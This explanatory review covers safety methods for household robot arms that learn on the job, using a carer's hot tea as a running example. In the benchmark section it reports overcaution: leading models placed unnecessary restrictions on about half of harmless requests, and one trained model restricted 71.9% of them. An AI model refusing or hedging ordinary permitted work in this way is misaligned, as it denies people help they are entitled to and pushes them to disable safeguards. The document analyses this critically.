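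The review step deserves more scrutiny because no person has to approve a new rule. GPT-5.5 both writes the plans and reviews the inspector's corrections, so if it misses a hazard when planning, it may well miss it again when reviewing. A bad rule that passes review would stay in the library for later tasks. But the rules are in plain English, so a carer could at least read the new ones once a week.

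On a real robot arm, the method changed plans sensibly. When asked to put a roll of tape on a shelf, the robot first moved a pair of scissors out of the way. Wu and colleagues say that the method works on plans and does not replace collision avoidance or motion control.

### Judgement or inspectable rules?

People who favour the model's own judgement can point out that no list of rules covers every room. The banana example shows what happens when a system applies a rule without common sense, and Sermanet and colleagues, who wrote hundreds of constitutions, agree that a constitution is not enough on its own. Rules written in advance also did poorly in the CORE simulation, which supports the same view.

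The case for separate rules is that a model's judgement is hard to inspect and may change without warning. A robot could lose a safe habit that nobody had written down when an engineer replaces its model or when it learns on the job. Sermanet and colleagues argue that a shared constitution also gives different models a common standard, which matters most for small on-board models that may lack the relevant knowledge. *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (2026) goes further and leaves the language model unchanged. A separate component approves or changes the model's proposed movements according to the measured clearance from obstacles, however confident the model is. Anyone can then change the model without relying on it for safety. Clearance alone would not protect the laptop, though, because tea carried 30 cm above the keyboard touches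 nothing but could still spill.

The two sides are closer than they sound, because in most recent systems a model uses its judgement to produce the rules and ordinary software enforces them. The evidence suggests that this is the right way to divide the work. CORE came within a few points of a robot that had the correct rules from the start, so a model can often work out the right rule. Safety Chip and the weight-limit test suggest that models are less reliable at following a rule once they have it.

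The weakness of this division is that software will enforce a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot should not accept a safety-critical fact merely because a model rates it as plausible. If the robot cannot tell whether the mug is full, it should look again, and if it still can't tell, it should move in a way that is safe either way. In practice, it would carry every opaque mug as though it were full.

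If the robot still gets a rule wrong, the carer may catch the mistake, because she can read a written rule.

### How current models score on hazardous instructions

Earlier benchmarks, including SafeAgentBench (2024), covered narrower abilities, such as whether a model accepts or refuses an instruction. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of responses. In each of its 1,632 tasks, the model receives an instruction with one picture or a short sequence of pictures and must decide whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the sequences, it can also try to recover from a failure or call a person. A correct answer needs the right response, the right reason and a workable next step.

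The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got 56.1% of the single-picture tasks and 61.5% of the sequences completely right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%. These scores are lower than the 92.3% from 2025 because this test requires much more.

Most of the leading models' mistakes came from too much caution. Claude Opus 5.5 went ahead without precautions in only 4.6% of the single-picture tasks that needed some intervention, but it put unnecessary restrictions on 49.2% of the harmless ones. A robot like that would often question or refuse harmless requests, such as making a cup of tea. It would seldom hurt anyone directly, but a carer who repeatedly has to deal with this may look for a way to switch the checks off.

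Precautions were the other weak point. In the sequences that called for them, even when GPT-6 Astra had chosen the right response and identified the right hazard, its next step or precautions were inadequate 27.1% of the time, compared with 20.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. An answer needed to include only half of the precautions on the reference list, so one that kept the mug upright but ignored the laptop could pass.

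Training can make a model too cautious. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 examples, which raised its single-picture score from 37.3% to 52.2%, but it then restricted 71.9% of the harmless sequences.

Some people will deliberately tell a robot to cause harm. In this test, the strongest models refused nearly all such requests, while some weaker models accepted most of them.

The benchmark tests planning but not whether the arm could carry out the plan, because the pictures come from AI-generated videos and no robot moved. A model can also answer some questions correctly from the instruction alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% on the single-picture tasks with the picture and 32.3% without it.

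### Asking when unsure

When an instruction like "bring her the tea" leaves out information the robot needs, the safe response is sometimes to ask a question. The leading models now recognise most of these cases. In the *EmbodiSafety* sequences where information was missing, GPT-6 Astra chose to ask 92% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 89%. Models built specifically for robots did badly, with RoboBrain2.0-7B asking 3% of the time and MiMo-Embodied-7B never asking.

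A robot that asks about everything is of little use, so it needs a rule for when to ask. A language model can attach a probability to each possible action, but the actions it rates at 80% are not necessarily right 80% of the time. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that corrects for this by checking the model's probabilities against past cases with known answers.

Suppose an engineer collects 19 household requests and records the right action for each. The model gives each possible action a probability, and the score for a request is

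score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the right action

The lower the score, the more the model favoured the right action. To keep errors to 10%, the engineer sorts the 19 scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 18 as the threshold. For a new request, the robot keeps every action whose score (1 minus its probability) is no higher than the threshold. If exactly one action remains, the robot does it, and otherwise it asks.

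The 18th smallest score works as the threshold because a new request is the same kind as the 19 old ones. Its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions among them, so the chance that it is no higher than the 18th smallest is at least 18 in 20, or 90%. The right action therefore stays on the list at least 90% of the time, however poorly the model estimates its own certainty. Poor estimates lead to a looser threshold, so the robot asks more often.

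Suppose the 18th score is 0.70, so any action with a probability of at least 30% stays on the list. The carer says "put it where she can reach it". The model gives 55% to the table on the person's left, 35% to the arm of the chair and 10% to her lap. The first two stay on the list, so the robot asks which one the carer means. If the model had given 85% to the table, only the table would have stayed, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

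The 10% error target covers all requests, including the ones where the robot asks. If it asks about 80 requests in 100 and acts alone on the other 20, all ten errors could fall among those 20, so half of the actions it takes without asking could be wrong. Ten per cent is also far too high for hot drinks. A target of 1% needs at least 99 recorded cases, and 0.1% needs 999. With fewer cases, the position runs past the end of the sorted list, so the robot rules out no actions and always asks.

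The calculation also assumes that new requests come from the same mix as the recorded ones. If the engineer recorded them in a test kitchen, they may not include a resident with a tremor or a carer who calls every hot drink "tea". In a home with such people, the model could repeatedly assign 95% confidence to the wrong action. The guarantee is an average over many requests, so it could hold across a thousand homes even if the robot made mistakes every day in this one.

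If a robot also learns on the job, each update changes its probabilities and the old threshold no longer applies. The carer's answers could supply new cases from her own home, but she would need to give at least nine for a 10% target and then start again after the next update.

Finally, the method chooses among the actions the model has proposed. If the model proposes "carry it quickly" and "carry it slowly", and both routes cross the laptop, the robot may ask the carer which speed she prefers.

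## How can harm be prevented while a robot is still learning?

A robot that learns by trial and error finds out what to avoid partly by making bad attempts. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* points out that a robot with no model of the consequences of its actions can avoid a destructive action only if it has already tried it or something similar. For example, an arm that has never tipped a cup far enough to spill it has no data on where that limit is.

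Developers also collect failures on purpose. *Learning While Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese robot maker AgiBot trained a policy on 652.5 hours of recordings before its robots began learning on the job. These included 39 hours of failed attempts and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored mistakes and unusual situations, together about 35% of the total.

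A mistake like this breaks a glass in a laboratory but could scald someone at the carer's table. The robot should therefore make its bad attempts in a laboratory or simulator wherever possible, and something other than its own experience has to prevent the rest.

### A limit on average harm

The usual mathematical approach, constrained reinforcement learning, gives the robot a cost as well as a reward. The software looks for the policy that

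maximises E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]
subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r is the reward at each step, c is the cost at each step, E is the average over all the runs the policy would produce, and d is a limit that an engineer chooses. A common way to solve this is to maximise reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a weight that the software raises when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers when it is below. In practice, the penalty for a spill increases only after the robot has spilled too much.

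A limit on average harm still allows single harmful acts. Suppose a robot that delivers tea may spill an average of at most 2 ml per delivery on people. It meets this limit if it drips 2 ml on somebody's sleeve every time, but also if it makes 99 clean deliveries and then empties a 200 ml cup into somebody's lap. At three cups a day, it would empty a cup into somebody's lap about once a month.

In theory, setting the limit to zero solves this, since costs cannot be negative and any chance of a spill would break the limit. But the robot can only estimate its average cost from past runs. After 300 deliveries without a spill, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 deliveries without a spill, or nearly three years of tea deliveries.

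The limit also applies only to the final policy, and earlier versions may exceed it. The safe-learning review covers several methods that try to keep exploration safe, but each needs something in advance, such as a set of situations known to be safe, a cautious starting policy or an accurate model of the robot. A carer has none of these, so the manufacturer would have to supply them.

### Checking every movement

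A safety filter applies to each movement, including those on the robot's first day. Suppose the arm must stay 0.3 m from a person. An engineer can make it slow down as it gets closer:

approach speed ≤ 2 per second × (distance − 0.3 m)

At 0.8 m the margin is 0.5 m, so the arm may approach at up to 1.0 m/s. At 0.4 m the margin is 0.1 m and the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at 0.3 m the limit is zero. If the policy commands 0.6 m/s, the filter does not change the speed until the arm is 0.6 m away, then starts to reduce it.

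If the arm always stays within this limit, it never crosses the line, because the margin shrinks more and more slowly. An arm that starts at 0.8 m and approaches as fast as the rule allows is still 0.37 m away after one second. The policy can explore freely within these limits, and the filter works without any information about what the policy has learned.

The guarantee depends on accurate measurements and on the arm following the filter's commands. The approach speed has to include the person's own movement. If the seated person leans forward at 0.5 m/s when the arm is 0.4 m away, the arm has to back away at 0.3 m/s. Delays can also let the arm exceed its speed limit. If the camera image is 0.2 seconds old, an arm approaching at 1.0 m/s appears to be 0.8 m away when it is really 0.6 m away, where the limit is 0.6 m/s.

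Even a filter that works perfectly covers only the harm in its formula. For the carer's drink, it leaves three gaps:

- **A spilled hot drink.** The formula contains the distance to the person and nothing about the tea, which can pour out of a tilted cup from half a metre away. The filter could even cause a spill by braking hard, as in the emergency stops that Hynninen and Kyrki measured. Tilt and braking need rules of their own.
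- **An unseen child.** If the cameras miss a child behind the chair, the software has no distance to put into the formula, so the arm keeps its full speed.
- **A wrong model.** If the load is heavier than the software assumes, the arm may not slow down as fast as the filter expects.

Engineers can add more formulas, including ones that a language model proposes, but a spill is hard to describe as a distance.

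### Filters learned from images

A newer kind of filter learns what a failure looks like. Engineers record a robot at work and label the images that show a visible hazard, such as spilled contents. They then train a world model, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z and predicts how z will change after each action. The filter computes a safety value for each situation:

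V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(next z after a) }

ℓ(z) is positive when the current situation is safe and negative when a failure has already happened. V is negative if the robot has failed or if no action can now prevent a failure. Suppose a cup is tilting but has not spilled, so ℓ is +0.3, and even the best available action leads to a value of −0.2. Then V is −0.2, and it is already too late. The filter therefore has to take over while V is still slightly above zero, and it does so with a second policy trained only to keep V high. The robot practises its escapes inside the world model, so they cost no real spills, although the recordings must contain some failures for the labels to mean anything.

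*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested this on real hardware. The filter protected against spills both when a trained policy controlled the robot and when a person steered it, so a filter can check the carer's movements as well as the robot's. The paper leaves theoretical and statistical assurances to future work, so it does not offer the kind of guarantee that comes with the distance formula.

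A learned filter can also make mistakes that are hard to see. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), it can accept an action that leads to a failure, and it can distinguish situations only if their compressed numbers differ. Hot and cold tea look much the same in ordinary camera images, so a filter that relies on those images would treat them alike.

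Unfamiliar situations cause a different error. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the training data never showed the robot entering a dangerous region, and the world model predicted that a robot entering it would jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the robot go in. The paper proposes treating situations where the model is uncertain as unsafe too, which makes the robot more cautious in unfamiliar places.

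The carer might be able to adjust such a filter herself while the robot is in use. *AnySafe* (2025) describes one that accepts a picture of what to avoid, so she could photograph a cup held over the laptop. During training, the software treats any image from its recordings as a possible example of what to avoid, so a photograph of a room unlike those recordings may work less well. She would also have to find out how similar a scene must be to her photograph before the filter steps in.

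### Detectors and limits on force and weight

A failure detector monitors an attempt and raises an alarm if it seems to be going wrong, so the robot can stop or call someone. Its usefulness depends on how rare failures are. Suppose 10 deliveries in 1,000 go wrong, and a detector catches nine of them but also raises an alarm on 5% of the good ones. Over 1,000 deliveries, which is about 11 months of tea deliveries, the carer would get 59 alarms, about 50 of them false. About one alarm a week is bearable, but she may learn to ignore them because most are false.

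Stopping is also not always the right response. A humanoid that loses power falls over, for example. *Knowing Their Limits*, from CMU's Robotics Institute, describes a monitor that warns operators when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely.

Limits on force and weight work even when other safeguards have failed. An arm with a force limit stops or gives way when something resists it, so it doesn't depend on a camera to detect a child behind a chair. A speed limit also helps, because the energy of a collision rises with the square of speed. If the arm's moving parts act like a 4 kg mass, they carry 2 joules at 1.0 m/s and 0.08 joules at 0.2 m/s. Lifting a 2 kg kettle raises the energy at 1.0 m/s to 3 joules and increases the stopping distance by half with the same braking force, which is a good reason to limit the weight a learning robot may pick up.

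These limits are built into the motors and their controllers, separate from the part that learns, so nothing a user teaches the robot can change them. But a force limit acts only after contact, and even a gentle collision can tip over a cup.

### Learning when a person steps in

Many systems rely on a person to prevent the harm that filters miss, and then learn from what the person did. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early example, Sirius, for robot arms. An operator watches the robot continuously and takes over by remote control when it makes a mistake or seems about to. Meanwhile, the software trains the next version of the policy on everything recorded so far.

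Sirius sorts the recordings into four classes: demonstrations, the robot's own actions, interventions, and the moments just before an intervention. It then weights each sample by

w = P*(class) / P(class)

where P is the share of the data that the class makes up and P* is the share it should have in training. If interventions are 10% of the data and should count for 50%, each one gets a weight of 5. Liu and colleagues reason that interventions happen in risky situations and are worth copying, while the actions just before them are what the person wanted to stop. Those get a very low weight. In two simulated and two real tasks, the policy's success rate beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots.

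A user's physical intervention is the closest any of these training methods comes to a safety signal. When a carer grabs the robot's arm because it is moving a cup over a laptop, the software learns to do less of whatever the robot was doing before. It does not learn why she intervened, and it gives preventing an accident the same weight as helping with a slipping gripper.

### RECAP: corrections plus practice

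RECAP, a method from the American company Physical Intelligence, also learns from the robot's unsupervised attempts. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a vision-language-action model on demonstrations of one task. The robot then practises the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over to correct mistakes.

Each step of an attempt costs one point. A successful attempt ends with no further penalty, and a failed one ends with a large penalty. From this, the software trains a value function, a second network that looks at the camera images and predicts the score from that point on. For an attempt that is going well, this is roughly minus the number of steps left. The software can then judge each short stretch of movement by its advantage:

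advantage = points during the stretch + value after − value before

Suppose the value function predicts −60 before a stretch of 10 steps and −45 after it. The advantage is −10 − 45 + 60 = +5, so the robot is five steps ahead of the prediction. If the value afterwards is −58, the advantage is −8 and the stretch went poorly. The software marks each stretch as positive or negative by comparing its advantage with a threshold, except that expert corrections are always marked positive. It then trains the policy on all the stretches with their marks. When the robot works, the software always gives the policy the positive mark, which makes it produce the kind of movement that was marked positive in training.

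RECAP more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success was about 90% or higher on every task except varied laundry. In a home that was new to it, the robot folded unfamiliar clothes for more than two hours without interruption, completing 50 items according to Physical Intelligence's own account, *π∗0.6* (2025). This demonstration gives no failure rate for homes, and the measured results come from the settings where the robots had practised. Folding laundry also carries little risk of injury, even when done badly.

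The time penalty is a problem when the robot carries the carer's tea. Suppose a detour round the laptop takes 200 steps and a short cut over the keyboard takes 150. If neither spills the tea, both are successes, but the detour scores −200 and the short cut −150, so practice pushes the robot towards the short cut. The robot could lose a rule the carer taught by demonstration because following it takes longer.

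RECAP can also remove bad behaviour if the people labelling attempts count it as failure. In one test, a robot had to leave a shirt with its collar centred and facing up, starting from a position from which it often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. The same method might well teach an arm to avoid laptops if a person marked every pass over a laptop as a failure. But at three cups of tea a day, 1,200 deliveries would take more than a year, and the arm would pass over the laptop many times while it learned.

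### Fleet learning at AgiBot

AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* (April 2026) describes a hypothetical home robot that brews tea in the morning and mixes cocktails at night, in a kitchen where the counter is slightly higher than in the laboratory. The company had 16 two-armed robots practise eight tasks, including brewing tea with hot water, cutting up fruit and restocking shop shelves. In four hours the robots collected about 60 hours of experience, including corrections from operators, and trained one shared policy.

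Scores averaged 0.95 across the tasks, compared with 0.76 for a policy that only copied demonstrations. The tea-making score rose from 0.64 to 0.89. On the four long tasks, a step completed with a minor flaw or one retry earned half a point, so their scores are not success rates. The tea-making score therefore does not show whether the robot lost points for dropping a tea leaf or splashing hot water.

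The reward is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. There is no explicit penalty for time, but the software discounts future rewards by 0.01% per step, at 30 steps a second. At the start of an attempt, success after three minutes is therefore worth 0.58 and success after five minutes 0.41, so this system also favours speed.

New versions of the policy reached the robots a median of 38 seconds after the software published them, which is too little time for anyone to test a new version with a full cup. Wang and colleagues say that their learning framework "does not explicitly model execution safety" and call for safety-aware learning and control in future work.

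### What the training signals say about harm

None of these systems has a separate signal for danger to people. Harm affects training only if it makes an attempt fail or leads someone to step in.

| System | What the robot learns from | How it treats a correction | How it treats the moments before a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirius | Weighted copying of people and robots | Raises its weight | Lowers their weight |
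| RECAP | Success labels and speed | Always marks it as good | Judges them by predicted progress |
| AgiBot's fleet | Success labels, with later success worth less | Stores it like any other action | Gives them the attempt's final label |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Copying successful attempts | Uses none after the expert stage | Does not apply |

The last column shows how each method treats a near miss. If the carer catches a cup above the keyboard and then finishes the delivery herself, AgiBot's method counts the whole attempt as a success, with no separate penalty for the drift over the keyboard. RECAP penalizes the drift only for the time it wasted, while Sirius does discourage it.

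Some labels do cover accidents. The earlier preprint of the RECAP paper, *π∗0.6* (2025), counts spilling the coffee as a critical mistake that makes an espresso attempt fail. But that attempt gets the same label as one that runs out of time, which was the most common reason for failure in box assembly. Training on that label therefore doesn't teach a robot that spilling a cup of tea is worse than serving it late.

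*Learning from Fleet Experience* uses very detailed rules to score its tests. Moving the vase more than 2 cm counts as a failure in the flower-arranging task, as does poking the table in the stool-assembly task. The rules cover objects and the order of steps but don't mention people. On three of the five tasks, standing idle for more than eight seconds at any step is also a failure, so a robot could lose marks for waiting for someone to move out of the way.

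In principle, a company that can define a 2 cm limit for a vase could also define a 30 cm limit for a face, record breaches separately from success and give them a much larger penalty. This would need a sensor that measures the distance on every attempt, because a carer pressing "good" or "bad" will not estimate it.

Newer training methods may make such labels easier to use. Physical Intelligence's later π0.7 model learns from recordings tagged with their quality and speed, and it matches the RECAP-trained specialist models on laundry, espresso and boxes, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Recordings could also be tagged with how close the arm came to a person.

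### When the person is untrained, late or absent

These studies mostly relied on experts or practised operators. Even so, in the AgiBot experiments, a method that learned by copying people's corrections gave only small gains on long tasks and did slightly worse on tea-making than the policy it started from (0.60 against 0.64). Wang and colleagues suggest that the corrections varied too much. Corrections from an untrained carer would probably vary more.

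An untrained person can also make a dangerous correction. If the carer pulls the cup away from the laptop and across the seated person's lap, RECAP marks the movement as good and trains the robot to repeat it. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot guarantee the best behaviour and that stepping in can be disruptive, but they still mark corrections as good because corrections help fix large mistakes. In a home, it would be safer to run the carer's corrections through the same safety filter as the robot's actions, and to exclude from training any that the filter had to change.

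A late correction prevents less harm and gives the robot worse training data. Physical Intelligence says the value of corrections is limited by a person's ability to spot the right moment and then correct well. An arm moving at 25 cm a second travels half a metre while someone takes two seconds to notice a problem and reach for the arm. If the software discounts only the last second before an intervention, but the cup had been over the keyboard for three seconds, the first two seconds enter training as acceptable behaviour. People tend to intervene later with robots that perform poorly, as in the experiment with coloured shapes, and a robot performs worst when it starts learning.

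Sirius depends on continuous monitoring for safety, so it has no safety mechanism when nobody is watching. RECAP and the 96-robot system can keep learning without corrections, as long as someone labels the results. But a person who comes back to find the tea on the table will label the attempt a success without knowing what route the robot took.

A home robot could record whether anyone is watching. When the carer is out of the room, its arm could keep to movements it has already practised under supervision and carry nothing hot. The robot should also not count unsupervised runs as approved.

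### Does later training erode earlier safe behaviour?

Neural networks can lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In March, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reported that large pretrained models retain earlier tasks well. But in May, *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting when researchers simply fine-tuned a model on one set of real-world demonstrations after another, and argued that earlier tests had overestimated the models' robustness.

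*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (November 2026) helps to explain the disagreement. Its model forgot almost nothing when tested on scenes like those in its training, but its performance on unfamiliar scenes fell further behind as training went on. A test in a familiar kitchen would have missed this loss.

All three papers measure whether robots complete tasks, not whether they still do so safely. The November result is still worrying for safety, because hazards often arise in unfamiliar scenes. An arm might still deliver tea perfectly on ordinary days but no longer slow down when somebody leans forward.

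Most of the change in that study happened in the layers that combine vision with language and in the part that produces movements, while the part that processes images changed little. A robot might therefore still see the laptop but no longer steer round it. While AgiBot's robots are working, the system keeps the vision and language part fixed and retrains only the part that produces movements. This protects the robots' general knowledge, but their learned habits of movement can still change.

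How a system stores old data also matters. RECAP goes back to the original pretrained model in every round and retrains it on all the data collected for that task, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift. It also trains a separate specialist for each task, so learning to fold laundry cannot affect how a robot carries tea. In the 96-robot system, each training process keeps only about the latest 3.2 hours of successful recordings, so a careful detour that somebody taught last month would no longer be included. Sirius matched its usual success rates with only 15% of its stored data, but a system could easily discard the recording of a single rescue without affecting those rates. Recordings of rescues and near misses should stay in the training data permanently.

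A safety filter outside the policy does not degrade when the policy changes, unless the two share a network. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* describes three designs: a filter trained on top of a frozen world model, a filter trained together with the world model, and a filter with its own image encoder. If the robot keeps updating the world model during use, only the separate encoder clearly stays as it was when tested.

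The other protection is to test each new version before it reaches the robot. The manufacturer could keep a fixed set of scenes, with water in place of tea and a dummy in the chair, and move the laptop or tip the dummy forward between scenes. Twenty runs would show whether a habit had disappeared completely, but even if all twenty were clean, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Larger tests take hours on a real arm, so a robot that keeps learning safely will have to receive updates much more slowly than AgiBot's robots do.

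## How can a robot show an untrained person what it has learned?

A carer cannot read a robot arm's policy, which may have changed since she last used the arm. Before she gives it a full cup, she may want to know what it is about to do, what it has learned in general, why it did something odd yesterday and what it cannot do. Researchers have different methods for answering each question, and answering one can leave the others unanswered. For example, the arm can make it obvious that it is taking tea to the person in the chair without showing whether it would go round a laptop on the way.

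### What will it do now?

A robot arm can show what it has learned through its movement, without a screen or a headset. Suppose the arm has picked up the tea and could take it to the seated person or to the carer, who is sitting next to them. If the carer already knew the destination, she would expect the cup to travel in a straight line. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) called movement predictable if it matches this expectation, and legible if it lets a watcher work out the destination early. The two can conflict because straight lines to neighbouring places start out almost the same. To be legible, the arm has to swing away from the person who isn't getting the tea first.

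Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect robots to move efficiently and reason backwards from what they see. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the arm is heading for a goal G:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

The model makes longer paths exponentially less likely. If every goal starts out equally likely, and the shortest path to each goal stands in for all the others, this becomes

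P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(distance from the start to G − distance from here to G)

So the watcher's belief in a goal depends on how much closer to it the cup has come. Suppose the tea is for a person 60 cm ahead of the cup and 20 cm to the left, while a carer is 60 cm ahead and 20 cm to the right, and distances count in units of 10 cm. After 20 cm in a straight line towards the person, the cup is 20 cm closer to them but also 14.5 cm closer to the carer, so the watcher is 63% sure the tea is for the person. If the cup instead moves 16 cm left and 12 cm forward, it is 15 cm closer to the person and 3 cm closer to the carer, and the watcher is 77% sure. This makes the whole trip about 5 cm longer.

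*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual score for a whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the true goal, and f(t) is a weight that is larger early in the movement. A score near 1 means the watcher identified the true goal almost from the start.

In the original experiments, people watched the first part of a recorded reach by a moving dot, a two-armed robot or a human, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The results confirmed that predictable and legible movements differ in practice as well as in theory. Exaggeration helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that people became less confident about the robot's goal once its path strayed too far from what they expected, so their planner limits how far it can stray.

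Most people near a robot are also doing something else. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk up and down a hallway, putting stickers on boards, while a wheeled robot drove in the opposite direction. The researchers measured how long before their closest approach the person and robot were already on course to pass with at least 80 cm between their centres.

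| What the robot's movement signalled | Seconds before passing | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, adapted to the person, with a wide early swerve | 1.63 | 23% |
| Passing side, adapted to the person, with a smaller swerve | 1.16 | 19% |
| Passing side, fixed in advance | 1.22 | 18% |
| Nothing deliberate | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | 0.08 | 9% |

Signalling the destination did no better than signalling nothing, probably because everyone in a hallway can see that the robot is going to the far end. Likewise, the seated person already knows the tea is for them. They need to know which side the cup will come from so that they don't lean into it.

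Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The two adaptive strategies still settled the passing side earlier (2.35 and 1.78 seconds before passing, compared with 0.81 with no signal), but the participants rated all the strategies about equally. Goyal and colleagues added the timing measure after their planned analysis, and the participants were mostly in their early twenties and fairly familiar with robots. The result is still encouraging because the movement helped people who hardly seemed to notice it.

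There is less evidence that legible movement helps someone who is supervising an arm. In the experiment with coloured shapes by Wang and colleagues, it did not make people's corrections significantly more accurate. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) had 15 people use a game controller to steer an arm towards one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, while software guessed which box they wanted and helped. The study compared ordinary help with legible help. Stopping the arm midway to ask people what they thought it was doing could have been unsafe, so the researchers instead asked how intuitive the robot's behaviour was and how well people had worked with it. The test therefore could not show directly whether people understood where the arm was going.

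An arm that learns on the job raises further problems. A legible swing could take the tea over the laptop, so a safety filter has to check it like any other movement. Training that rewards speed, as RECAP's does, would also tend to remove the swing because it makes the trip longer. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* describes a learned policy with adjustable legibility, tested only in simulation and without human observers. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), another learned system needs somebody to tune the exaggeration by hand and doesn't account for how ambiguous the scene is. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot with an obvious goal can still surprise people by jittering or abruptly changing its plan. A sudden change of direction may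 matter more to somebody sitting beside a hot drink than knowing where the arm is going.

### What has it learned?

A single delivery shows the carer only what the arm does with the table as it is that day. The headset previews that Moorman and colleagues tested go a little further by showing a taught skill on several objects, but the carer still has to work out which situations to check. In machine teaching, software chooses a few examples that reveal as much of the policy as possible.

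Suppose the arm's score falls by 1 point for each second of travel and by a further w points for each second the cup is above the laptop. The carer does not know w. In one scene, the short cut takes 10 seconds, two of them above the laptop, and the detour takes 14. If the arm takes the detour, then 14 ≤ 10 + 2w, so w is at least 2. In another scene, the table is crowded and the detour takes 20 seconds. If the arm now takes the short cut, then 10 + 2w ≤ 20, so w is at most 5.

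The two examples together show that the arm avoids the laptop but will cross it to save ten seconds. The carer would want to know that before using a real cup, and the arm can show it in an animation. A hundred ordinary deliveries in which the shortest route never passes the laptop would not reveal it. In general, each example tells a viewer that

w · (features of the chosen path − features of the alternative) ≥ 0

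where w is now the full list of weights. This rules out every set of weights that would have made the alternative better. The software keeps many guesses about what the viewer currently believes, updates them after each example, and next shows a case that the viewer would probably get wrong.

Viewers can still draw the wrong conclusion. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that shows videos of itself merging in front of other cars. One person concludes that the car is aggressive and another that it likes changing lanes. The arithmetic also needs a reward function with readable weights. With a large neural network, software can instead find and show the moments that affect the result most.

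In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis posted in August 2026, Narayan (2025) tested whether people learn a robot's policy better if they also see mistakes. The idea comes from mathematics lessons in which pupils explain and correct a wrong answer. Narayan recruited 39 people online, aged 21 to 77, and taught them the policies of two simulated robots on small grids. One robot delivered a package, losing points for mud and gaining them at recharging stations. The other could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each move. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and other features so that people could not rely on what they already knew about them.

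Everyone watched the same demonstrations and then took short tests in new layouts. Fourteen people only predicted the robot's route. Another 13 predicted the route and explained their prediction in writing. The other 12 saw a wrong route, usually one that many people in an earlier study had chosen, and had to explain and correct the mistake. People who answered wrongly saw the right route beside their own. Everyone took a final test straight away, and 30 returned for another one 24 to 36 hours later.

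The results did not support any of the thesis's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct predictions, in the points their routes lost compared with the best route, in how much they felt they had understood or in how taxing they found the learning. The groups given erroneous examples or written explanations improved slightly by the later test while the group that only predicted got slightly worse, but those differences could easily be chance (p = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for points lost), so they are weak evidence for the abstract's claim that both methods improve retention. Only 8 to 12 people per group took the later test, and Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 per group and perhaps 40, so the study leaves open whether showing mistakes helps.

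The difference between the two robots was much clearer. People understood the delivery robot much better than the skateboard robot, whose costs and benefits were more closely balanced. If the same is true of the tea task, a few examples could teach a carer that the arm goes round laptops, but she might not remember exactly when it stops doing so. That is a reason to make the laptop rule a hard limit, which is safer and easier to explain.

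A robot can also mark the parts of a task it has not learned well. Habibian and colleagues tested this with 12 people who corrected a robot arm by hand while it assembled a chair. Their software trained several copies of the policy from different random starting points. A computer screen showed the arm's next position as a ball, which was green if the copies gave similar positions and red if the positions differed by more than a set amount.

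When people had to judge from the arm's movement alone, they misread which chair leg it was trying to fit 35% of the time. One person "corrected" an arm that was reaching for the leftmost leg by moving it to the rightmost one. With the coloured balls, nobody made this kind of mistake, and the arm ended up closer to the right positions. It did better still when people saw the markers in a headset and wore a wristband that squeezed when the arm approached an uncertain position. The headset and wristband were tested only together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Most participants had used a robot before, and all were between 21 and 35.

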